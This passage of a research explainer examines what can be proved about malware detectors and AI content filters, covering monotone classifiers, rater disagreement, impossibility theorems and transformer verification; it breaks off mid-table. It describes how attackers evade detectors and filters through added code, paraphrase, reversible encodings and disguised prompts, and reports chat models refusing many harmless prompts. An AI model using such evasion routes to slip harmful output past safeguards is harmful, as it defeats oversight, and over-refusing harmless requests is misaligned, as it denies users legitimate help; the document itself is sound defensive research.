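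f(S ∪ o) ≥ f(S)

This holds for apps of any size and for strings that never occurred in training.

Herzog and colleagues tested five attacks that insert up to 100 pieces of harmless code into a malicious app. None of them evaded MalSets. Against detectors without monotonicity, the strongest attack worked on an average of 96.4% of the malware they had previously caught. The monotonicity constraint that gives MalSets its guarantee also lowered its F1 score on unmodified apps from 48.1% to 38.4%. The F1 score combines missed malware and false alarms. Other monotone detectors lost between 23% and 65% of their F1 score.

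When attackers modified every malicious app and the detectors retrained on some of the modified apps each month, the unconstrained version fell to 36.7% against one type of attacker and 30.3% against a more persistent one, while MalSets stayed at 38.4%. MalSets' guarantee covers only additions, so an attacker who can remove or disguise suspicious code may still evade it.

Monotone detectors are already in use. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues proposed one in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (2018), and Microsoft deployed its first models based on the idea in its antivirus service later that year. In 2019 Microsoft had three such models, one of which protected an average of 200,000 devices a month from malware that no other model caught. Its product documentation still lists monotonic models among the product's defenses. No company appears to have deployed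 a classifier trained with Chen and colleagues' loop or repaired with REGLO, for either malware or content moderation.

Microsoft found that its monotonic models detected less malware overall than ordinary ones, so it runs both kinds and uses another model to combine their results. If that model can override a monotonic detector, an attacker may still be able to change the final verdict by adding harmless features.

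## What does a proof about features leave open about the text behind them?

A feature-based text filter gives a text t the score f(φ(t)), where φ is the feature map and f is the classifier. The proofs described so far concern f, but they also apply to texts. If f has a property on every vector in its domain, it has that property at φ(t) for every text t, because φ(t) is one of those vectors.

Suppose a filter counts the words in a message that appear on a list of violent words, and a verifier has proved that f blocks every vector with a count of three or more. The filter then blocks every message with three or more listed words, whatever its subject or style. Pierazzi and colleagues similarly prove that an attacker can disguise an object successfully only if some permitted change to its feature vector changes the verdict. A proof that no such change exists therefore rules out the attack on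 real objects too.

A counterexample found among feature vectors does not always carry over to text, because some vectors match no possible message. For example, no message can contain three violent words and be only two words long.

The guarantee also depends on the domain and on the code that computes φ. A proof for messages of up to 500 words does not cover a 2,000-word message, unless the filter shortens or rejects it. If the code fails to count a misspelled word, the filter may let a violent message through without violating the property.

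### Texts with identical features

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, wrote 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, along with 200 harmful prompts for contrast. One of their contrasts is between "kill a Python process", which means stopping a running computer program, and "kill a person". The table shows how a filter with two word lists would read three such requests:

| Request | Violent words | Computing words | Harmful? |
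|---|---|---|---|
| How do I kill a Python process? | 1 | 2 | no |
| How do I kill a person? | 1 | 0 | yes |
| How do I kill the person who wrote this Python process? | 1 | 2 | yes |

If the filter uses only the list of violent words, all three requests have the same feature vector. Adding the list of computing words separates the question about a person from the question about a process, but the last request still has the same vector as the harmless one. Even a separate count for every word in the dictionary would not be enough, because "I want to help my neighbor, not hurt him" and "I want to hurt my neighbor, not help him" contain exactly the same words.

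If a harmful text and a harmless text have the same features, any classifier f gives them the same score and is wrong about one of them, as it would be for a spam account and a genuine account that share the same 15 numbers. A verifier checking monotonicity would not report a problem, because equal scores satisfy it. Developers have to change the feature map, because no change to f can fix the error.

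A language model reads words in order, so it can distinguish these texts, but it may still react too strongly to single words, which Röttger and colleagues call lexical overfitting. With its original system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the harmless prompts and partly refused another 22%. It fully refused 24 of the 25 prompts in which a context such as a video game made a violent phrase harmless. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% of all the harmless prompts. Both were chat models from 2023 rather than safety classifiers.

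Replacing word counts with a language model's embedding also makes properties harder to state. A moderator can understand and defend the rule that more violent words never lower the score, but the same rule about the 212th number in an embedding has no clear connection to harm.

### A paraphrase changes several features

Monotonicity and stability cover changes to one feature at a time, but someone who rewrites a message usually changes several at once. Pierazzi and colleagues describe the same problem in software and call the additional changes side-effect features. For example, adding a function call to an app may require new parameters and imported code. These additions can raise or lower the classifier's score, and an attacker generally can't calculate their effect in advance.

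Consider a filter with the score

s = v − 0.2n

where v is the number of listed violent words and n is the total number of words. It blocks messages that score 0 or more, and its score is monotone in v. If "kill" and "terminate" are both on the list, "Kill the process" scores 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so the filter blocks it. "Please could you kill and terminate the process for me now" scores 2 − 2.2 = −0.2 and gets through, although it has more listed words. The proof of monotonicity is still correct, because it compares only messages of the same length.

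Developers might want to prove that two texts with the same meaning always get the same verdict, but a verifier would need a formula for "the same meaning". Pierazzi and colleagues point out that even for programs, no algorithm can decide in general whether two are equivalent. They therefore define equivalence by a set of automated tests and usually rely on people to judge whether an altered object looks plausible.

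A property of feature vectors could cover paraphrases without defining meaning, but it might cover too much. "End the process" means the same as "Kill the process" and has the same length, but its count of violent words is 0 instead of 1. If the classifier had to give the same verdict for every pair of vectors that differ only in this way, it could never distinguish no violent words from one, even in messages where that difference matters.

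Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, found that paraphrases also caused large changes in the safety scores of guardrails based on language models. They then trained six open-source models to score paraphrases more consistently, which reduced the variation by about 58% and raised accuracy by about 2.5% on average. Training towards the mean or median score of a set of paraphrases, however, could make a model less safe. Their method reduces the problem for the kinds of paraphrase they tested, but it cannot prove that no other paraphrase changes the verdict.

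### Why harm has no exact definition

If a program could decide exactly whether any given text is harmful, developers could use it as the filter. They would need a separate classifier only if the program were too slow, and a verifier could then check the classifier against the program. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that a program that could compute the verdicts of the ideal judge of harm, which appears in theoretical work on filters, would itself be a filter. Without such a program, researchers need a substitute. Kezins and colleagues, for instance, use a sample of known harmful prompts to define harm.

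The closest thing most platforms have to a definition is a written policy. *CoPE* (2025) explains that platforms write rules for frontline reviewers as "black and white codes" to minimize personal judgment. The rules become more exacting as policy teams try to cover more edge cases, and they often tell reviewers when to pass a case on for closer review.

Even a detailed policy may allow more than one decision. *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026) argues that rules based on principles are ambiguous by design, so a moderator can often defend several decisions about the same post. A formal property could accept any defensible decision, but someone would still have to work out which decisions are defensible for each text.

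Harm also depends on facts outside the text. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) argue that harm often depends on what the user wants to achieve. A user may present a malicious request as fiction or education, and a harmless request may contain alarming words.

Whether a chatbot prompt leads to harm also depends on the model that answers it. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) compared the replies of seven models to 6,000 prompts, 53% of them labeled "malicious". Only 509 prompts (8.5%) drew a harmful reply from at least one model, and 18 drew one from all seven. If a filter should block exactly the prompts that lead to harmful replies, the correct verdict on a prompt can change when a company replaces its model.

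### How often people disagree

Experienced moderators often disagree about the same content. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) analyzed 4.3 million moderation records from 24 Reddit communities over five years. Moderators disputed one case in seven, often because the user's intent was unclear. Almost half of the disputed cases involved automated decisions.

Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa:

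κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is how often two raters agree, and c is how often they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. In *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic language models, annotators agreed on 85.8% of 1,440 replies. They would have agreed on about 50% by chance, so kappa is 0.71.

Agreement was lower in *DisaBench* (2026), which examines harms to disabled people, and in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), which applies the written policy of the social network Bluesky. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) measured agreement between automated judges instead of people.

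| Source | What the raters judged | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| SalamahBench | whether a reply was safe | 0.71 |
| Ferrao and colleagues | whether a difficult prompt was harmful | 0.55 |
| DisaBench | whether a reply was harmful | 0.31 on average |
| Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content? | which of two moderation decisions was better | 0.27 |
| RAG-Safety-Bench | safety, according to three automated judges | 0.47–0.66 |

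These figures do not estimate disagreement on ordinary content. Ferrao and colleagues chose prompts to which a group of classifiers gave a probability of harm between 35% and 65%. The new labels matched the original dataset's labels for only 72% of those prompts. Agreement also depends on the question being asked. When Röttger and colleagues judged whether a chatbot had refused a request, rather than whether the request was harmful, agreement was at least 0.89 on a similar scale.

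Resolving disagreements between raters can noticeably change the results. The raters in DisaBench disagreed on 143 of 525 replies. Of the replies they agreed on, they rated 17.5% harmful. After another rater decided the disputed cases, the share for the whole set was 23.6%.

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, distinguish three causes of disagreement between raters: mistakes in doing the task, ambiguous policies and differences in values. They studied 350 chatbot conversations, each rated by 123 people. Some raters misunderstood the task and marked a safe reply as unsafe because the user's message was harmful. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, which the policy did not clearly address. Better instructions can correct misunderstandings, and a clearer policy can settle ambiguous cases.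 But when people's values differ, developers have to decide whose judgment the filter should follow.

Language models also interpret the same policy differently. In the Bluesky study, one model classified a post as intolerant because it targeted Christians, while another classified it as rude because of its crude language.

### The loop needs a judge

Anyone can check a counterexample to monotonicity by running the classifier. If the requirement is that a filter block every harmful request, a request the filter allows is a counterexample only if it is harmful, and a person or another model has to judge that. A judge who calls a harmless request harmful causes the repair step to train the filter to block it, and if the judge misses a harmful request, the search-and-repair loop discards a real violation.

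False reports become a larger share of the total as the filter improves. Suppose the search returns 1,000 requests that the filter allows, of which 50 are harmful. A judge that recognizes 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones will report 45 real violations and 95 false ones. If the filter improves until only 5 of the 1,000 requests are harmful, the same judge will report 4 or 5 real violations and about 100 false ones, so most repairs based on its reports would make the filter worse.

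Repair can also be impossible because the judge calls one text harmful and another with the same features harmless, which would require f to both block and allow the same vector. The judge may be right both times, as with the requests about Python, or may have made a mistake. Developers can't tell which from the failed repair, so they have to examine the texts.

A second judge may not show which label is correct. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) examined 33 replies on which a human rater and an automated judge disagreed, and found that both had sometimes applied the scoring rules inconsistently. The researchers kept all the original labels because they could not establish which were correct. The automated judges in RAG-Safety-Bench often disagreed about individual answers, but their averages over many answers generally showed the same trends.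 That can be enough to compare two models, but a repair loop acts on individual verdicts.

An imperfect judge can still be useful for training. Ferrao and colleagues used a language model to judge whether a classifier had correctly described a user's intent. In a sample of 100 cases, the judge agreed with an expert 74% of the time, while two human raters agreed 80% of the time. Training that based part of the classifier's reward on the judge's verdicts gave the best average results on five safety benchmarks. However, when a training loop that relies on such a judge stops finding violations, developers know only that the judge recognized none in the texts it examined.

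### Theoretical limits on filters

Some filtering problems have no perfect solution, even when harm is clearly defined. The known impossibility theorems concern filters that must separate harmful texts from harmless ones. They do not affect proofs of properties that are defined without reference to harm, such as monotonicity.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov et al., 2023) distinguishes filters that check for patterns, such as banned words, from filters that judge meaning. One of its arguments is about programs, which language models can read and write. Rice's theorem states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Therefore, no filter can correctly classify every program by what it does.

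Rice's theorem assumes unlimited memory. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it does not strictly apply to real systems, whose inputs, outputs and memory are all finite. If text length is limited, there are finitely many texts, so a complete list of correct verdicts could exist in principle, although it would be far too long to compile. A filter can also block every program it cannot analyze without contradicting the theorem. Such a filter can stop every harmful program, but it will block some harmless ones.

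Another of their results covers answers of limited length. It assumes that a language model can rewrite its answer in any reversible code a user specifies, and that a coded answer counts as harmful if the user can decode it into a harmful one. A filter that receives only the answer has no information about which codes the user knows. Any text could stand for a harmful one, so the filter has to allow all answers or none.

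This result depends heavily on its assumptions. Glukhov and colleagues note that language models made mistakes when following complex instructions, although tools that run code could remove this limitation. The result also does not apply directly to a filter that reads the user's request together with the answer, but such a filter may still miss harmful content that a user assembles from harmless answers in separate conversations. A provider could prevent this by allowing only pre-approved inputs and outputs and checking all their combinations, but the system would then be much less useful.

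In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that for some language models, someone can create harmful prompts that no filter running much faster than the model can distinguish from innocent ones. The proof assumes that the filter must accept nearly all prompts from a varied source of innocent ones, and that time-lock puzzles exist. These are cryptographic problems that are quick to create but take a long time to solve, even with many processors.

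*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) states that the result for prompts holds for any definition of harm, so an unclear definition is not the cause. But the result is about some models, and the 2025 paper acknowledges that the behavior of the model in its proof may be contrived. The theorem rules out a general filtering method that works for every model without access to its internals, though it does not establish that any particular commercial model is impossible to filter.

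Ball and colleagues prove that having more computing time than the language model may not be enough for a filter that checks the model's answers. The proof assumes that neither the model nor the filter can measure the harm directly, for example because the harm consists of long-term consequences. They note that such a filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to determine.

Limiting the length of prompts helps less here than it does with Rice's theorem, because a short prompt can still contain a puzzle that takes the filter too long to solve. Refusing when unsure does not help if the filter must accept innocent prompts, because it cannot distinguish them from the disguised ones. Developers could accept more false alarms, restrict which prompts users may send, or give the filter about as much computing time as the model.

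The filter could also read the language model's internal states, as in *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026). The theorems about prompts and answers do not cover such filters, but Glukhov and colleagues caution that it could be hard to guarantee that they detect harm reliably.

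## Can a transformer be checked on every possible text?

Some requirements for a text filter need no judge of harm. Suppose a platform wants its filter to block any text that contains a given string, such as the address of a known scam website. The requirement has the same form as the properties of feature vectors:

for all texts t: if t contains the string, then f(t) is at or above the blocking threshold

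An ordinary string search would enforce this rule more simply than a language model. But the rule is a good test case, because a verifier that can't decide whether a transformer follows it is unlikely to verify a more useful property.

### Tokens and attention

Before a transformer processes a text, another program divides it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model turns each token into a vector, which usually also depends on the token's position. Each layer then updates these vectors through attention. For every position, it scores each position in the text, converts the scores into weights, and takes a weighted average of the vectors. A small ReLU network combines this average with the position's own vector. After the last layer, a classifier computes its verdict from the result.

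Most language models convert scores into weights with a formula called softmax. Theorists also study simpler versions, which differ in how they treat the highest score:

| Type of attention | Weights for the scores 2, 2 and 0 |
|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.47, 0.47, 0.06 |
| Hardmax | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Unique-hard, ties go to the leftmost position | 1, 0, 0 |

A text can have any number of tokens, unlike a feature vector, which has a fixed length. Attention also multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the input. Verifying a ReLU network becomes a linear problem once it is fixed which units are on, but in a transformer these products remain. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) gives the products and softmax as the reasons transformers are harder to verify.

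### Does any text get through?

To check the rule about the string, a verifier would search for a text that contains the string and that the filter accepts (lets through). In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study the simplest version of this search, which is to determine whether a given transformer accepts at least one text. Their results concern encoders, which read a text and return a verdict or a set of vectors instead of writing a reply. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, a filter for malicious prompts, is an encoder.

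Sälzer and colleagues prove that the problem is undecidable for encoders that use hardmax and exact numbers, which means no program can give the right answer for every such encoder, however long it runs. They prove this by showing that an encoder can check solutions to an undecidable puzzle.

The puzzle has a set of tiles and rules for which tiles may be side by side and which one above the other. The player must fill a triangle with one tile in the first row, two in the second, and so on. The triangle can have any number of rows, but it must begin with one specified tile and end with another. Tiles can represent the contents of a computer's memory, with one row for each step of a computation, so a solution exists only if the computation finishes. Deciding whether a computation will finish is Turing's halting problem, which no program can solve for every computation.

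A text can describe a filled triangle row by row, with one token for each tile. For example, the text A B C D E F stands for a triangle with A in the first row, B and C in the second, and D, E and F in the third. Sälzer and colleagues build an encoder with four layers that accepts a text only if it describes a correct solution:

1. The first two layers calculate each tile's row and column from its position in the text.
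2. The third layer compares each tile with its neighbors. The tiles beside it are the previous and next tokens. The tile below it is as many tokens later as the number of its row. C is in row 2, for instance, so the tile below it is E, two tokens later.
3. The fourth layer combines all the comparisons into one verdict.

The same four layers work for a triangle of any size. A verifier that could decide whether this encoder accepts at least one text could therefore decide whether the puzzle has a solution, which no algorithm can do.

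The construction also applies to the rule about a forbidden string. Every correct solution contains the specified first tile, so we can use that tile as the forbidden string. The encoder then blocks every text containing it if and only if the puzzle has no solution, and no verifier can decide this for every set of tiles.

### Limits on length and precision

The proof relies on texts of unlimited length and on numbers that become more precise as texts get longer. Sälzer and colleagues also examine what happens when developers restrict one or the other:

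| Restriction | Decidable? | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The number of bits grows with the logarithm of the text's length | no | |
| Limited text length, with the limit in unary | yes | NP-complete |
| Limited text length, with the limit in binary | yes | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Fixed number of bits, positions follow a repeating pattern | yes | in NEXPTIME |
| Fixed number of bits, any encoding of positions | yes | NEXPTIME-hard |

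The two results on completeness apply to any class of encoders that includes the hardmax encoders from the proof.

A length limit makes the problem decidable because it leaves finitely many texts to check. The NP-complete version is as hard as finding a monotonicity violation in a ReLU network. A violating text can be confirmed quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case.

The notation matters because complexity theory measures running time against the length of the problem's description. A limit of 512 tokens takes 512 strokes to write in unary but ten digits in binary, where each extra digit doubles the permitted length. With a binary limit, even running the encoder once can take time exponential in the length of the description. NEXPTIME-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, whether or not P = NP. For a particular filter with a limit of 512 tokens, however,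 both versions describe the same search.

An encoder that computes with a fixed number of bits can distinguish only finitely many values, so a very long text must contain passages that don't affect the verdict. Removing them gives a shorter text with the same verdict. Sälzer and colleagues prove that if the position encoding follows a repeating pattern, an encoder that accepts at least one text also accepts one whose length is at most exponential in the encoder's size, so a verifier can stop searching at that length. Whether the encoder accepts any text is still decidable without a repeating pattern, because a fixed number of bits can represent only so many positions before the values repeat or stop changing.

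### Violations in extremely long texts

Other transformers may accept only texts that are far longer still. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, study unique-hard attention in models that can restrict attention to earlier tokens. If ties go to the rightmost position, a layer can find the most recent token of a given kind. This is enough to check a counter written in the text. In one example, an accepted text has 16 blocks, each with a four-digit binary number, a letter and a separator:

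0000a#0001b#0010a# … 1111b#

At each separator, the model retrieves the number before the previous separator and checks that the new one is larger by 1. Every accepted text has 96 symbols when the numbers have four binary digits. With 20 digits, it would have about 23 million, but the model's size grows only polynomially with the number of digits.

Bergsträßer and colleagues then put many such sequences one after another, like the rows of a table, and add rules for entries in the same column. The text can now describe a computation with 2ᴺ memory cells, where N is the number of digits in the counter. One such computation counts through every value of a number with 2ᴺ bits. For a number with 1,024 bits, the shortest accepted text has more than 10³⁰⁸ symbols. Developers could test such a filter on every text of up to a billion tokens without finding any that it accepts.

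Deciding whether a transformer of this type accepts at least one text is EXPSPACE-complete, so any method that always gives the right answer needs exponentially growing memory in the worst case. The same is true of deciding whether two such transformers give the same verdict on every text, which developers might want to know after compressing a filter. But if layers can use only earlier tokens and attention ties always go to the leftmost position, deciding whether the transformer accepts at least one text is in NEXPTIME.

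### Softmax attention

The 2024 paper left open whether the problem is also undecidable for softmax. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proves that it is, even for encoders with only two attention layers and no information about token order.

They use Hilbert's tenth problem instead of tiles. No program can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a whole-number solution. For example, x² = 2y² + 1 has the solution x = 3 and y = 2. A text can represent this solution with three copies of a token a and two of a token b, in any order.

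An encoder can check the solution because softmax becomes a plain average when all scores are equal. With a marker at the end, the text has six tokens. The encoder gives each b the value 1 and every other token the value 0, so the average is 2/6. A ReLU unit keeps this number at the three positions with an a and outputs 0 elsewhere. Averaging again gives (3 × 2/6)/6 = 6/36, which is the product of the two counts divided by the square of the text's length. In the same way, the encoder can calculate x² as 9/36, 2y² as 8/36 and the remaining 1 as 1/36, and confirm that the equation holds.

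These fractions need more digits as the text gets longer. In *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) prove that the problem is undecidable even if only the calculations inside attention become more precise with length. If the precision is fixed everywhere, any two softmax transformers that ever give different verdicts do so on some text of at most exponential length. In the worst case, the shortest such text is exponentially long.

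### What this means for a deployed filter

A deployed filter stores numbers with a fixed number of bits and can read only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window. Meta's *Prompt Guard*, for example, has a window of 512 tokens. The undecidability theorems do not apply to such a filter, because a program could in principle run it on every text that fits in the window and then stop.

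In practice, there are far too many texts to check each one. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, texts of 20 tokens. A computer that checked a trillion texts per second would need about 10⁸² seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. There are about 10²⁴⁰⁶ texts of 512 tokens. The rule about the forbidden string concerns only texts that contain it, but if the string is three tokens long, that still leaves about 10⁸¹ texts of 20 tokens.

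The context window of such a filter usually limits the search much more than its fixed precision does. Fixed precision guarantees that a verifier needs to check only texts up to some exponential length, but the window already excludes any text over 512 tokens.

A verifier would have to rule out most texts without running the classifier on them, as solvers do with the on-or-off combinations of a ReLU network. Exact solvers can do this for small transformers, but according to *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) they do not scale to the dense softmax attention of ordinary models. Bergsträßer and colleagues write that the practical tools for verifying feedforward networks largely cannot handle transformers.

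Even a complete proof for the window wouldn't cover longer texts. Meta recommends splitting long prompts into segments and scanning each one. If a split falls in the middle of the forbidden string, neither segment contains it, and the filter may accept both without violating the proved property. Developers could prevent this by making the segments overlap by at least the length of the string. They would also have to account for tokenization, because the same letters can form different tokens depending on the letters around them.

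### Complete proofs for small transformers

As with ReLU networks, these worst-case theorems don't show that any particular filter is hard to verify. A filter that blocks everything satisfies the rule about the string, and examining its last layer may be enough to prove that it does. The difficult cases in the proofs are transformers built to check tilings or run enormous counters, and a filter trained on spam may not contain anything like them. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for classes of transformers that cannot represent such counters and may therefore be easier to verify.

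Researchers have checked some very small transformers on every input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer models to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs. Running each model on all of them took about 2⁴⁷ operations, and the models were 99.92% accurate on average.

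Gross and colleagues then examined how the models worked. Attention gave much more weight to larger numbers, and the model copied the number with the most weight. The researchers could therefore cover many inputs with one calculation and prove an average accuracy of at least 95.3% with about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer. Even shorter proofs gave much weaker guarantees, such as 70.2% with 2²¹ operations, largely because they had to allow for small, unexplained effects combining in the worst possible way. All these results limit the share of errors, so they do not guarantee that any individual answer is correct.

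*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) proved properties that hold for every input in a small set. One model had about 8,000 parameters and a vocabulary of 32 tokens. It had to choose the right closing quotation mark in one task and the right closing bracket in another, with 128 possible inputs for each. A solver proved that the relevant part of the model agreed with a short reference program on every input. Running the model on each input would have been enough to show this. But the solver also proved that the answer stays the same under any sufficiently small change to the model's final vector, and there are infinitely many such changes, so they could not all be tested individually.

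To verify part of a model the size of GPT-2, Somani had to rebuild that part, removing a type of layer that is hard to encode and replacing the relevant attention heads with fixed rules. The rebuilt part for quotation marks had only three connections, and the solver verified it on 1,280 prompts in 67 seconds. The solver also found a prompt outside this set for which the property failed. The part for brackets was harder to isolate because the extracted version was exact only when it included all 144 attention heads. All of Somani's proofs assume exact arithmetic.

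### Models designed for verification

If developers choose a simpler type of model from the start, they can sometimes prove a property for texts of every length. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) does this with C-RASP, a small programming language based on counting. C-RASP programs can be converted into softmax transformers.

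A C-RASP program can count how often the string "ab" has occurred so far. With each new letter, the count stays the same or rises by 1, so once a text contains "ab", the count remains at least 1 however the text continues. This argument considers only one step at a time but covers infinitely many texts. Jiang and colleagues automate such proofs by translating C-RASP programs into a language for control software, for which good verifiers already exist.

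They also use the verifier in a counterexample-guided loop. A search tool looks for a C-RASP program that classifies a set of labeled examples correctly, and the verifier checks that the program accepts only texts that a specification allows. For a text filter, the specification could allow only texts without the forbidden string, and the labeled examples could cover what else the filter should block.

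With a time limit of 300 seconds, the loop succeeded for 11 of 18 simple test languages. For the language of texts that contain "ab", it took 145 seconds to find a program and 10 seconds to verify it. Each success came with a proof covering texts of every length. The verifier cannot succeed in every case, because the undecidability theorem by Yang and colleagues also applies to C-RASP. The test languages also had tiny alphabets and exact definitions, so these results don't show that a C-RASP program could recognize spam or dangerous requests.

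Developers who want to keep an ordinary transformer can use a verifier that is sound but incomplete, which the undecidability theorems do not rule out. It can bound the output of each attention layer instead of calculating the model's exact behavior. The bounds are usually too loose to prove anything about all texts at once, but they can be tight enough for small changes to a single text.

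## What can be proved about limited changes to a text?

A verifier that cannot handle every text can instead check a defined set of changes to one text. Suppose a platform lists acceptable replacements for each word of an abusive comment, such as synonyms and common misspellings. A 20-word comment with six options per word, including the original, has 6²⁰, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁵, variants. The verifier has to prove that the filter classifies them all the same way. This is a local property defined by a list of replacements instead of a distance.

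### One set of boxes for all the variants

Suppose a comment has twenty words, with six options for each. A language model represents each word by an embedding, a vector of numbers. For each position in the comment, the verifier finds the lowest and highest value of every entry across the six vectors. These limits form a box that contains all six. Passing the twenty boxes through the network once, using interval bounds, gives limits on the output that hold for every variant of the comment. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) uses this method for lists of replacement words.

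The boxes also contain vectors that belong to no word. Suppose "kill" has the vector (3, 1) and its only permitted replacement, "hurt", has (1, 3). The filter adds the two entries and blocks the text if the total is 3 or more. Both words score 4, so both are blocked. But the box runs from 1 to 3 in each entry, so it includes (1, 1), which scores only 2, and the verifier cannot prove that the filter blocks both words. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) starts from a tighter shape with the permitted options at its corners. In this example, the shape is the line between the two words, and every point on it scores 4.

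### How attention widens the bounds

In a transformer, the ranges have to pass through attention, which *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* writes as

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values that the model computes for each position, and d is the length of a key. Multiplying queries by keys gives the scores, and attention averages the values.

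Interval arithmetic already loses information when it multiplies queries by keys. If the same number x, between −1 and 1, appears in both a query and a key, the product of the two entries is x², which lies between 0 and 1. Interval arithmetic treats the two factors as unrelated and returns a range from −1 to 1.

Softmax adds more error. If two positions have values 2 and 1, and their scores can each be anywhere from 0 to 1, then each weight lies between 0.27 and 0.73. A verifier that bounds the weights separately gets an upper bound of 0.73 × 2 + 0.73 × 1 = 2.19 on the output. But the weights must add up to 1, so the true maximum is 0.73 × 2 + 0.27 × 1 = 1.73.

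*Vertex-Softmax* calculates this maximum exactly. It proves that the extreme output occurs when every score is at one end of its range. With 20 positions, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, such combinations. But the positions with the largest values must have their highest scores and the rest their lowest, so only about 20 candidates remain. No method that uses only the ranges of the scores can do better. The remaining error comes from relationships that the ranges leave out, such as the way replacing a word changes its score and its value together. The method improved verification on small attention models for images.

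Another approach avoids calculating the range of every attention weight. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) builds attention networks that are robust by design, to test verifiers. Its proof first shows that no permitted change affects which position has the highest score. It then bounds the change in the output, because softmax weights change at most half as much as the scores. If later layers cannot amplify that change enough to cross the decision boundary, the classification stays the same.

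Interval bounds widen through the network because each layer starts with the widened ranges from the layer before. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the bounds grow exponentially with depth and that they gave no usable result for BERT, which has about 110 million parameters.

### A verified toxicity filter

The most direct test on harmful content is *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2026). Chen, Ladner and colleagues trained a small transformer to separate neutral comments from offensive or hateful ones, then tried to prove that replacing words would not change its classifications.

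Some verifiers use zonotopes, which describe a set of vectors as a center plus several directions, each multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. Entries that depend on the same number change together. If one entry is 2 + β and another is 3 − β, a zonotope preserves the fact that their sum is always 5, whereas giving each entry its own interval would only show that the sum is between 3 and 7. A 2020 verifier allowed changes to at most two words of a sentence. A 2021 successor used zonotopes to allow changes to all of them.

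The toxicity model has three transformer blocks and represents each token with an embedding of only eight numbers. Chen, Ladner and colleagues trained the embeddings first, moving words on a public list of profanities closer together and unrelated words farther apart. They then kept the embeddings unchanged while training the rest of the model on labeled comments.

The researchers used the embeddings rather than a dictionary to define the permitted replacements. For each of a set of common toxic words, they found the 50 nearest tokens and took the largest distance to any of them as the required radius. Distance means the largest difference in any single entry of the embeddings. For each comment, the verifier searched for the largest radius within which all the words could change at once without changing the verdict. A comment received a certificate if that radius was at least as large as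 the required one.

The model classified 95% of its test data correctly, and the verifier certified 25 of the 50 comments. The largest provable radius ranged from about 0.0004 to 0.0063 across comments, while the embedding entries spanned a range of 1.7. Because the verifier is incomplete, a comment it did not certify may still be robust.

The 50% figure has other weaknesses. The paper describes the comments as held out in one place and as drawn from the training data in another. A certificate means only that the verdict stays the same, so a toxic comment that the model misses can also receive one. Neighbors in the embedding space are not always equivalent words. The paper's examples of toxic terms include "gay", whose neighbors include "bi" and the word fragment "ker". The proof covers an invented misspelling only if its vector falls inside the proved region.

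A second experiment shows how much certification depends on the embeddings. Chen, Ladner and colleagues trained models to predict salaries from short descriptions of people and checked whether gendered words could change the prediction. With ordinary embeddings, "male" and "female" were 0.76 apart and no sentence received a certificate. With specially trained embeddings, each word's 50 nearest neighbors were within 0.0003 of it, and a model with eight blocks received certificates for 90% of sentences. A model with ten blocks received them for only 12%, although both models were 88% accurate. The researchers could not tell whether the larger model was less fair or only harder to verify.

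### A region may contain few real sentences

When changes to a text are measured as distances between vectors, verifiers prove statements about regions of vectors. But developers care about sentences, and most vectors in a region don't correspond to any sentence. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) calls this problem the embedding gap.

Researchers studied two filters that could screen questions before a chatbot answers. One recognizes users who ask whether they are talking to a machine, and the other recognizes medical questions. A language model converts each sentence into a vector, and a small network classifies it. The verifier analyzes only the small network.

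For each sentence that the filter should catch, the researchers drew a region around its vector and tried to prove that the network would catch everything inside. They also generated new variants of the sentences, with typing errors, changed words and, for the medical questions, rewording by a language model, and counted how many fell into any of the regions. The table gives the results for an ordinarily trained network and the verifier ERAN, which relies on bounds:

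| Region around each sentence | Proved, robot questions | New variants inside, robot | Proved, medical questions | New variants inside, medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
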